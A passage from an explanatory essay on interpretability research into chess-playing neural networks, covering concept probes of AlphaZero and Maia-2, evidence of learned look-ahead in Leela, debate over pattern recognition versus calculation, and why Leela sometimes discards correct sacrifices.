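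Lomasov and colleagues also made a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Probes trained on ordinary positions did worse on these. With the best method, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, for example from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts. They take this to mean that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding.

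The data don't fully support this reading. A probe trained on ordinary chess may fail on Chess960 because the probe itself learned something specific to ordinary positions. New probes trained only on Chess960 often scored even lower, but that is to be expected with only 40 positions per concept. The fall in late layers may also have the same explanation as in AlphaZero, where the network could have already used the information or stored it in another form. However, the network plays far worse at Chess960 than at ordinary chess, which is better evidence of a weakness outside familiar positions than the probe scores are.

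The reverse problem, in which probes detect a concept that the network doesn't use, is more serious for claims about understanding. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated it with Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human of a given rating would play. The user can change the rating without changing the board or the network's weights. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones.

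Their probes of Maia-2 for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were right about 96 per cent of the time, and this accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting. The probes detected a threat just as well when Maia-2's predicted move left it unanswered as when the move dealt with it. At the low settings, 94 per cent of the predicted moves failed to deal with the relevant concept, for example by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece.

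Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into move probabilities, separately for each concept. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80.0 per cent when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest setting. The activations at low settings therefore already contained the information needed to find the better move. A layer retrained for one concept helped little or not at all with others, so the retraining hadn't simply improved the network's play in general.

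Unlike AlphaZero, Maia-2 is rewarded in training for copying human mistakes. Training a network to win should make it less likely to ignore a threat it has detected. The 172 concepts also describe the current position, and Jiao and colleagues leave long-term positional judgement to future work. Even so, the experiment shows that finding an exposed enemy king in AlphaZero's activations wouldn't be enough to establish that AlphaZero made a sacrifice because the king was exposed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) comes a little closer to testing whether a network uses a concept, by measuring how the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish's concept scores.

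### Correlates and concepts without a name

A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept. In the case of the queen exchanges, for example, the probe for Stockfish's total score had apparently learned to detect available captures that the score leaves out. Testing on new positions doesn't solve this problem if the correlation holds there too.

Changing the concept and observing the network's response would address this, but it is hard to change one thing at a time in chess. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen stands between its king and an enemy piece, so moving the queen to safety leaves the king in check. A tester could change the network's activations instead, but this may put the network in a state that no real position produces, and its output may then mean very little.

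Probes also work only for concepts that someone has already defined. McGrath and colleagues therefore used a second method, which splits each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without any list of concepts. They could interpret some of these patterns. One in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. They couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Chessformer* reports more success with a newer method on Maia-3, where many of the features matched forks, pins and other familiar tactics. Some features became clear only when the researchers could see which squares activated them.

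Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seems to find meaning in certain patterns that "actually make little sense for humans". Because AlphaZero is so strong, he suspected that these patterns do make sense and that people may be missing something important about chess. If AlphaZero's strangest sacrifices depend on such patterns, researchers can't probe for them until someone works out what the patterns are.

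## Whether Leela's network looks ahead without searching

Most of the probes for human chess concepts test for facts about the current position. If a single forward pass also computes future moves, what looks like intuition is partly calculation. The policy head might immediately favour a sacrifice because the network's layers have computed that it wins by force, which would make it a sham sacrifice in Spielmann's sense.

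Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs of such calculation in Leela. They studied a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters, run without tree search. A slightly smaller Leela network, also playing without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They use "look-ahead" to mean only that the network represents particular moves it is likely to play later and uses them to choose the current one. They reserve "search" for comparing several lines of play, and their experiments don't test whether the network does this.

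### Puzzles that a weak network fails

In one position from Jenner and colleagues, Black's king stands on h8 behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6 with check, and Black has to take it with the h7 pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third in this line.

The researchers began with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. To remove the many that could be solved from the look of the position, they gave every puzzle to a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters and dropped it if that network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, because if it failed a puzzle, the researchers wouldn't know which wrong line to look for.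 The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent.

In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Before the filtering, the share was 47 per cent. The experiments are therefore largely about sacrifices that are followed by a forced line.

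### Swapping activations between two boards

Activation patching needs a second board that differs slightly from the first. A program made small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. It kept only changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to under 10 per cent but barely affected the tiny network's preference, so each change mattered for a reason that the tiny network did not detect. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, where any piece blocks the line between the rook on h4 and the king on h8, so the sacrifice no longer leads to checkmate.

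The researchers then patched the activations for one square in one layer at a time from the altered board into the original, and recorded how far Leela's probability for the knight move fell. The most important square was h6 in the early layers and g6, where the knight lands, in the late layers. Both results follow from the network's design, since the inputs differ only at h6 and the policy head scores a move from the squares where the piece starts and lands.

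In the middle layers, though, the important square was h4. It is empty on both boards and matters because of the rook's move two turns later.

The same pattern held on average over the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a fall in log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For a strict comparison, they took whichever square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the squares of the first and third moves. Patching that square lowered the log odds by at most 0.55 on average, which would cut 50 per cent to 37.

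### One number in an attention head

Information about h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the score of the knight move. In a transformer, attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, and the weight sets how much information one square receives from the other. When the researchers patched Leela's 360 heads one at a time, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect.

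In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square (from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). The researchers set only this weight to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move then fell by more than 1.5. A fall of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together generally had a much smaller effect.

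The effect was smaller in the remaining puzzles, and L12H12 is clearly only part of the mechanism. When the opponent's reply was to a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing that one weight. The head may specialise in sacrifices that the opponent accepts.

Another ablation blocked the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 29 heads whose weights follow the way a rook moves, 27 for bishops and 22 for knights. The knight puzzle illustrates the method, although its line was too short for the experiment. The ablation would cut the flow of information out of h4 in the rook heads, except back to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but not the check it gives from there. In 60 per cent of the longer puzzles tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads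 for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

### Reading the third move from the activations

The last experiment used a probe modelled on L12H12. It compares the activations for the square of the first move with those for every other square to predict where the third move will land. A second probe then predicts where that move starts. In the knight puzzle, the third move goes from d4 to h4. Using activations from after layer 12, the first probe predicted the landing square correctly in 92 per cent of puzzles that it hadn't trained on. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

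As with the probes of AlphaZero, a high score doesn't show that the network uses the information. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that with the probe alone he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about the mechanism. Removing the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes of similar size. The team also had no case where adding a direction made Leela choose a different sensible move. The evidence linking the information to Leela's choice comes from the patching and ablation results, which need more interpretation because a square could in principle matter for some reason other than a future move.

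Jenner also said that the effects are large but don't appear in every puzzle. He could explain many of the exceptions after looking at them by hand, though he granted that this might not persuade a reader. Nobody knows the order of the network's steps. It might start from a desirable checkmate and prepare for it, or it might take each candidate move and check what could follow.

A newer and stronger Leela network, BT4, seems to do something similar. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split its computation into features and switched them off to see which affected a move. They traced the same combination, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by checkmate by the rook from h4. Some features represented that the h7 pawn guards g6. At the same time, a group of features for rook attacks was active on h4, and a feature in layer 14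 carried that information to g6.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues and asked how far ahead the effect reaches. Cruz also counts each player's turn as a move, so the fifth move is the solver's third and the seventh is the solver's fourth.

Whether Leela's network looks ahead without searching depends heavily on where the moves land. Cruz labels each line with one digit per move and repeats a digit when a move lands on the same square as an earlier one. The knight sacrifice is labeled 112 because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4.

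| Label | Where the moves land | Effect of patching the third move's square | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands on the first move's square, the third move elsewhere | Largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | Three different squares | Smaller | None |
| 122 | The third move lands on the reply's square | Smallest | None |
| 111 | All on one square | Same square as the first move | L11H10 and L11H13 |

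The order was much the same two moves later. The fifth move's square mattered a lot in lines labelled 11223, where the opponent captures on two squares in turn before the last move lands on a third, but hardly at all in lines labelled 11233. L12H12 could carry information directly from the fifth move's square to the first. The network therefore appears to reuse one mechanism at different depths, which would be surprising if it had stored each combination separately. However, at least one type of line didn't fit the rule.

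Evidence of look-ahead is weak by the seventh move. The probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, and patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most types of line. "Seven moves ahead" is therefore the outer limit of what the evidence supports, and only four of those moves are the solver's own.

Cruz also found that L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't. A person would calculate a line the same way whether it ended in checkmate or won a rook. Relying more on a different head for checkmates looks more like a collection of specialised skills than one general procedure.

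Whether a sacrifice works depends on the opponent's reply, yet neither study found much effect from patching the reply's square, even though Cruz's probes could decode that square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles were too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best defence doesn't make the first move look worse.

To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and gave a fairly high probability to one continuation after each. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if Leela compares the two lines, though the effects were smaller than in the main experiments. Jenner told Filan about an informal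 test that also suggests such a comparison. In a few positions with two routes to checkmate, disrupting one route left the value head's estimate high, but disrupting both lowered it.

Cruz concedes that none of this settles whether the network plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way.

### The case for stored patterns

In the comments under Jenner's post presenting the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a user of the forum LessWrong called p.b. argued that learned patterns explain Leela's play. On this view, Leela has learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it learns that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

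A pattern like this has to include the state of h4, because the rook must be able to land there. Interfering with h4 would therefore disrupt either the pattern or a calculation, and a probe could predict the rook's move from either. However, a network that looks ahead could combine a knight sacrifice with a bishop's block without training on examples of the two together, whereas a network that relies on stored patterns would need such examples.

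Strong human players don't calculate this sacrifice either, according to p.b., who would play it instantly in a fast game. If p.b. is right about Leela, it chooses the knight move by intuition in Chase and Simon's sense, even though the pattern spans three moves.

Jenner replied that the two readings are ends of a spectrum. A network could learn the trick for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn more generally that the h7 pawn can't safely leave its file, and apply this to captures on g6 by other pieces. Jenner saw no point in this progression where a pattern becomes an algorithm. He put Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same heads work in a wide range of positions. But p.b. answered that no sharp boundary is necessary, because some mechanisms are plainly pattern recognition and would still produce all the experimental results.

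### A test on composed problems

For a different kind of evidence, p.b. used composed problems, which people invent to have surprising solutions. These often look unlike positions from real games. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German association for chess composition, p.b. kept those that follow the normal rules and whose solutions Stockfish confirmed. Leela isn't trained to find the quickest of several wins, so p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274 of them, White forces checkmate in fewer than ten moves.

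Leela's policy head picked the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 positions, but the value head did not rate those positions as almost certain wins, as it should have if the network had found the checkmate. The average predicted chance of winning was about 40 per cent where the policy head picked the right move, however long the mate, and about 30 per cent where it didn't. When White was far behind in material, the average for the solved positions fell towards zero, although White had a forced win.

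A rough calculation suggests that Leela found the win in at most about one in seven of the solved mates. This assumes that it rates a win it has found at 100 per cent and otherwise rates solved mates like unsolved ones, at 30 per cent. Finding one win in seven would raise the average for solved mates to 40 per cent. The solved and unsolved problems may also differ in other ways, as p.b. acknowledged, so even the ten-point gap might have nothing to do with look-ahead.

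The test also compared short mates with long ones. For people and for search-based engines, a longer mate is usually harder. Leela solved the longer ones more often, and p.b. took this as a further sign of pattern recognition, since short problems tend to have stranger first moves. On puzzles from ordinary games, however, Lin and colleagues found the opposite for BT4 without search:

| Checkmate in | Puzzles solved |
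|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.6% |
| 2 moves | 97.0% |
| 3 moves | 89.0% |
| 4 moves | 77.6% |
| 5 moves | 70.7% |

(A move here includes both players' turns, as chess players normally count.) The networks and the puzzles both differed. Depth is a poor way to tell look-ahead from stored patterns, because both would produce a decline with depth. Stored patterns would do so because long combinations vary more and each one is rarer in training.

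Jenner responded to the winning probabilities by suggesting that the composed problems may be too hard. Leela might often not understand the position and get the first move right by luck, because it happens to be a natural move. For that reason, his own team had discarded puzzles whose first move the tiny network could find. The same filter had occurred to p.b., who left it out because critics could then say that the test used only problems chosen to defeat such networks.

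Jenner and colleagues also repeated the patching and ablation experiments while measuring the value head's output, the predicted chance of winning, and found much the same effects. This is some evidence that, in their puzzles, information about the coming moves reaches the evaluation. The two results are compatible if Leela looks a short way ahead in tactics that resemble its training games and mostly guesses in composed problems.

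By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. mostly agreed. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b. accepted that the results fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps. They still disagreed over whether the composed problems rule out a substantial role for calculation. The problems don't rule it out, because a network can calculate well in some positions and fail in others.

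In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's own pawn from g2, which has no apparent bearing on the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7 per cent. A program that tried the queen move and checked for legal replies would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn. This suggests that something else in the network was competing with look-ahead, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in Leela.

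### An experiment that could separate them

Telling an algorithm from stored patterns would require controlling what the network trains on. In the comments, p.b. described one such experiment. A network learns both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate. The experimenter removes one tactical theme from the checkmate examples but leaves it in the examples of good moves. A network that looks ahead could still predict checkmates with that theme by following the moves it has learned. One that relies on patterns would have no examples linking the theme to checkmate, so p.b. expected it to score close to zero.

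Jenner expected success if the theme was narrow but was unsure about a broad one, such as every checkmate on the back row. He thought success would be more likely if the two predictions shared most of the network. This sharing is a weakness in the design, because features the network learned for choosing the right moves might also help it predict checkmate without looking ahead.

A cleaner test would remove a combination from all of the training data but keep its parts. For the knight sacrifice, the experimenter could remove every position in which a bishop can block a rook's checkmate, but keep other checkmates by rooks and other blocks by bishops. The experimenter would then give the trained network the knight puzzle with a black bishop on d2. If the network still chose the sacrifice, it would be relying on the pattern. If it rejected the sacrifice, it would have combined two elements that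 appeared only separately in its training data. A second network, trained with an equal number of random positions missing, would show whether the loss of data alone explained a failure. The experimenter could also remove increasingly broad classes of position to show roughly where the network lies on Jenner's spectrum.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran an experiment of this general kind on another network that plays without search. They trained it to copy Stockfish's moves on data that excluded every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece.

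The network was then tested on 1,000 puzzles of the unfamiliar kind and 1,000 ordinary ones. Its first choice matched Stockfish's in 67.7 per cent of the unfamiliar puzzles and 70.5 per cent of the ordinary ones, and it found the whole solution in 54.7 and 58.8 per cent respectively. It did worse when more of the game changed. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it finished last against five versions of an engine built for chess variants.

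The small drop on the puzzles shows that the network doesn't need to have trained on a particular set of pieces to solve puzzles with it. The drop is weaker evidence about look-ahead, because a third queen on the board needn't change the tactic that solves the puzzle, and the network may have learned that tactic from other positions. To decide between Jenner's reading and p.b.'s, the experiment would have to remove positions from training based on a tactic they share.

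### Quiet positions

Even a clear result would cover only positions with a forced win. Jenner and colleagues chose the most tactical 2.5 per cent of a set of tactical puzzles, and every one of p.b.'s problems has a forced solution. In the discussion under his post, Jenner said the mechanisms his team found seem much less common in random positions, while much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal ones. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that the network always does some look-ahead, but that simpler judgements are often enough to decide the move.

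These methods are hard to apply to positional sacrifices because they require knowing the third move in advance, both to choose a square to patch and to have a right answer for the probe. After such a sacrifice, the opponent usually has several reasonable replies, and the player's next move depends on which one is played. Look-ahead of the length Cruz found also couldn't justify a positional sacrifice on its own. The benefit of AlphaZero's bishop sacrifice in the French Defence took about twelve moves to show in Stockfish's evaluation. A network that looked four of its own moves ahead would still have to evaluate a position in which it was a piece down with no visible gain yet.

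The closest case in this research is a middlegame position from Lin and colleagues in which White can keep the advantage only by sacrificing a knight on e5. One of the researchers' annotators, a player rated above 2100, might well have preferred a natural developing move with the bishop, but BT4 ranked the sacrifice first, at 42.7 per cent. The features behind the move concerned opening a file for White's rook, a later queen check on f7, developing the same bishop, and a likely queen move in reply. Some of these are threats a few moves ahead, and others are positional compensation. This is a single position, which the researchers chose and interpreted using their own labels for the features. They found no feature for how the knights work together on c3.

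## Sacrifices that Leela's network finds and then discards

When BT4 chose a pawn capture over an immediate checkmate, something else in the network seemed to outweigh look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such reversals inside the 15-layer network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, again without tree search. A much-expanded version from late 2026, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, reports thousands of puzzles in which the network ranks the right move first partway through a forward pass but ranks a different move first at the end. Most of the discarded solutions are sacrifices.

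### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's network keeps a list of activations for each square, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, the policy head turns these lists into move probabilities. The logit lens applies the policy head to the lists after an intermediate layer instead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) uses the technique on another chess network and describes it as treating the intermediate activations as if they were the final output.

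Leela needs a slightly modified version because its layers also rescale the activations as they go. Each layer has two steps of the form

**h**′ = Norm(*α***h** + *f*(**h**))

where *f*(**h**) is what the step adds, *α* is a constant of about 2.34, and Norm brings the result back to a standard scale. To read layer *k*, Sandmann and colleagues set *f*(**h**) to zero in all later layers and leave the scaling in place. The activations then reach the policy head in roughly the form it expects, but without any later computation.

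The policy head never trained on such input, so the readings could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers had the readings from different layers play each other. (They number the layers from 0, which makes the last one layer 14.)

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
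| Layer 14 (normal output) | 2268 |

Readings from deeper layers play better, although their strength changes little across a long middle stretch and then rises by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. The readings therefore carry information about good moves. But each reading only shows the move the network would output if its computation stopped at that layer, so a reading at layer 10 is not a decision that the network later reverses.

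### One sacrifice, layer by layer

In one puzzle, White's rook stands on g3, between White's queen on f2 and Black's queen on h4. The rook can take on g7 with check. Black recaptures, and White's queen takes Black's queen along the open diagonal. Stockfish puts White about six pawns ahead after the rook's capture and at least two pawns behind after any other move.

These are the logit lens readings for the solution and two other moves:

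| Policy read after | Rook takes g7 | Queen takes a7 | King to f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2.9% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Layer 0 | 53.0% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
| Layer 1 | 35.0% | 52.4% | 0.3% |
| Layer 5 | 63.7% | 33.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 10 | 82.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 80.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Layer 13 | 50.8% | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Layer 14 | 31.6% | 0.3% | 53.0% |

Before the first layer, a pawn move ranks first, with a probability of 59 per cent. The rook capture immediately replaces it, briefly falls behind a queen capture that would leave the rook undefended, then leads again from the next layer through layer 13. The king move has almost no probability until layer 12, but the network chooses it at layer 14, even though it is a losing move.

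The value head gives White a 71.8 per cent chance of losing in the puzzle position. After White takes on g7, it gives White a 99.5 per cent chance of winning. After the king move, it gives White a 91.1 per cent chance of losing. A program that tried each legal move once and compared the value head's estimates would have played the sacrifice.

Other reversals are larger. In one puzzle, Black can give up the queen and force checkmate on the next move. The network gives this sacrifice a probability of 88.3 per cent at layer 12 but only 5.8 per cent in the output, where a queen retreat ranks first. Some reversals are very narrow, such as one where a queen sacrifice that forces mate gets 35.99 per cent and a pawn move gets 36.12 per cent.

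The last layers also promote some sacrifices, so they can't just contain a rule against giving up pieces. In one puzzle that the network solves, Black gives up a bishop with check to uncover an attack by a rook. A simple capture leads with 86.8 per cent at layer 3, while the bishop move stays below 2 per cent through layer 5. The bishop move takes the lead at layer 12 and finishes at 92.9 per cent.

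### What the forgotten puzzles have in common

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer of the network solves it but the final output doesn't. The network solves 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Their later results imply that about 450 of its failures, or roughly two in five, are forgotten puzzles. Forgotten puzzles also occur in several other Leela networks of different sizes.

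Some forgetting is to be expected, because the readings fluctuate and a network with many layers has many chances to rank the right move first at least once. But the solution involves a sacrifice in 57 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and only 26 per cent of the solved ones, and that difference needs explaining. A solution counts as a sacrifice here if the player's material balance falls below its starting level at any point, which includes sham sacrifices. Part of the difference may be that sacrifices are harder to find.

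For closer study, the researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from the full Lichess database, using much the same filter as Jenner and colleagues. To ensure that the network could find the continuation after the first move, they also required it to assign each of the solver's later moves a probability of at least 50 per cent. Sacrifices make up 87.3 per cent of this set, but the filter favours them. In 98.3 per cent of the puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaces that first move with a quiet one.

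The first layers favor captures and checks in general, as in the rook puzzle, where the right move leads after a single layer. Puzzles often start with such moves, so an early layer might rank the correct move first without having computed anything about the line. In that case, the later layers would not be discarding anything the network had worked out.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten set. In 85.9 per cent of the puzzles, patching the square of the third move reduced support for the correct move more than almost any patch to a random square did. A probe predicted the third move's destination with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. The network therefore usually represents the continuation of a sacrifice it later rejects.

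A stricter question is whether the network needed that information to rank the correct move first at layer 13. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles where the patching result indicated look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. They cut the single connection in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The correct move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent when they instead cut every other connection in that head. Cutting the matching connection in a second head as well raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 per cent.

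These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes through the network. But they don't show how many of the forgotten puzzles the network first solved by calculation and how many it got right only because it tends to favor captures. I think the result is good evidence that the network sometimes works out a sacrifice and then discards it, and weaker evidence of how often this happens.

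### What the value head knows

In 97.0 per cent of the filtered forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the policy head chose. That sounds as if the two heads disagree, with the value head in the right. But the value head is then judging two new positions, each with a move already played. On the puzzle position itself it does no better than the policy head:

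| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

Sandmann and colleagues compared the value head's estimate with one built up from the policy head's own choices. If *π*(*m*) is the probability of move *m*, and *V*(*s*, *m*) is the value head's estimate after that move, the constructed estimate is

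*V̂*(*s*) = Σ *π*(*m*) · *V*(*s*, *m*)

This calculation gives a 23.0 per cent chance of winning a forgotten puzzle, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 per cent. More than half of that chance comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9 per cent and which the value head estimates wins about three times in four. The value head's direct estimate is therefore about right for a player who usually misses the sacrifice.

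So the network represents the continuation but makes too little use of it when choosing a move. It rates the position as good once the sacrifice has been played, but has no hidden evaluation of the position as winning before then. In a forced line, playing one move is often enough to make the win clear.

### A late shift towards safe play

Since a quiet move so often replaces the solution, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. They measured it with the Stockfish 8 scores that had served as human concepts in the probing of AlphaZero. For a concept *c* and a layer ℓ, the concept preference is

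Δ*c*ₗ = Σ *π*ₗ(*m*) · [*c*(*s*ₘ) − *c*(*s*)]

where *π*ₗ(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move *m*, and *s*ₘ is the position after that move. The formula gives the average change in the concept if a player picked moves at random with that layer's probabilities.

As an invented example, suppose a position has two legal moves. An attacking move raises the player's score for threats by 40 hundredths of a pawn, and a quiet move lowers it by 10. If a middle layer assigns the attacking move a probability of 70 per cent, its preference for threats is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25. If the final layer assigns that move 20 per cent, the preference falls to 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0.

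This measure describes how each layer's favoured moves change the board. Unlike a probe, it does not test whether the activations contain a concept.

The researchers averaged this preference over 10,000 positions from games between computer engines and focused on four concepts: the safety of the player's own king, the weakness of the opponent's king, the threats the player makes and those the player faces. In the early and middle layers, the preference is for moves that make threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, it shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. By the output, the four preferences have similar values, which suggests a more even balance between attack and defence than in the middle layers.

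These are average tendencies in ordinary positions, so they can't explain any particular forgotten puzzle. The measure also covers only the change after one move, so it may miss that a sacrifice exposes the enemy king three moves later. "Safety" is the researchers' label for a group of Stockfish's calculations. Nobody has yet identified what the network itself computes when it favours a safe move.

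### Steering against safety

Steering can test whether the shift causes the forgetting. For each concept and layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in each activation would alter the concept preference of the final output. Averaging over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares gave one direction, **v**, of length 1. They then added a multiple of it to the activations on every square:

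**h**′ = **h** + *α* · *H* · **v**

Here *H* is the average length of the activations at that layer, and *α* sets the strength of the push. This *α* is unrelated to the constant in the network's own formula. Setting it to −0.5 pushes the activations away from the concept by half their average length, which is a large intervention.

Reducing the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the final layer, gave the best result. The researchers chose the strength of this change on one random half of the general set and measured its effect on the other half, so that the choice wasn't tailored to the test puzzles. They repeated this 200 times. The solve rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent.

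With *α* fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the general set. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent in the filtered set, which had not been used to choose *α*.

Fifty random directions, tested the same way, did much worse on average, so disturbing the network isn't enough. The choice of concept also mattered. When the researchers let the procedure choose from all the Stockfish terms, it chose one of the four safety concepts in each of the 200 repetitions.

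Nearly all of the forgotten solutions start with a forcing move, so a push towards captures and checks might find many of them without any judgement about safety. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidates. Concepts that separate these moves better also tend to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety concepts still worked clearly better than this relation would predict. The fourth, the player's own king safety, barely beat the prediction and helped only in the last layers.

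The same push also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. In those puzzles, it must have promoted a move that no layer had ranked first, rather than restoring an earlier first choice. It could have done the same in some of the forgotten puzzles, which counts against explaining them simply by suppression.

Steering the network earlier, by pushing it towards attacks on the enemy king at layer 2, worked almost as well. The solve rate was 92.1 per cent, though the network failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. The researchers then applied the logit lens to the 240 forgotten puzzles that this push recovered. Support for the right move changed little from its usual pattern through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. If the push had simply made the network favour forcing moves, the gain should have appeared much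 earlier. The pattern fits better with the push weakening the suppression of the right move at the end of the network.

The solve rates don't show whether the steered network would play better. The safe move is right far more often in ordinary positions than in puzzles, and the 129 lost puzzles suggest that steering can make the network miss correct moves. All the patching, ablation and steering results also come from a single network, so a late preference for safety may not be what causes forgetting in the others.

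### Whether training asked for the safe move

Leela's policy head is trained to match the visit counts of a search, not to solve puzzles. If a training search would also have chosen the king move in the rook puzzle, the network would only be matching its training target.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the training search on every puzzle, with the settings used to generate this network's training games. On the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the correct move, which had the most visits in 99.4 per cent of cases. The searches were short, with a median of 861 visits. They examine every legal move at least once, so they include a sacrifice even when the policy head gives it a low probability.

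The network would therefore have had to learn the sacrifice if these positions had come up in training, but they almost certainly never did. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network learned a preference that makes sense in its training games and applies it in positions where it is wrong. The test rules out a faulty training target, but it doesn't distinguish such a preference from other reasons a network of limited size might misjudge rare positions.

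In 77.5 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the reading from layer 13 was closer to the search's visit counts than the final output was, by the measure used in training. This is partly because the researchers selected these puzzles for having a wrong final answer. On the solved puzzles, the layer 13 reading was closer in only 7.3 per cent.

The full engine repairs nearly all of these mistakes. The researchers ran it with its normal policy head and again with the policy read from layer 13, leaving the value head unchanged:

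| Nodes searched | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 | Solved puzzles, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
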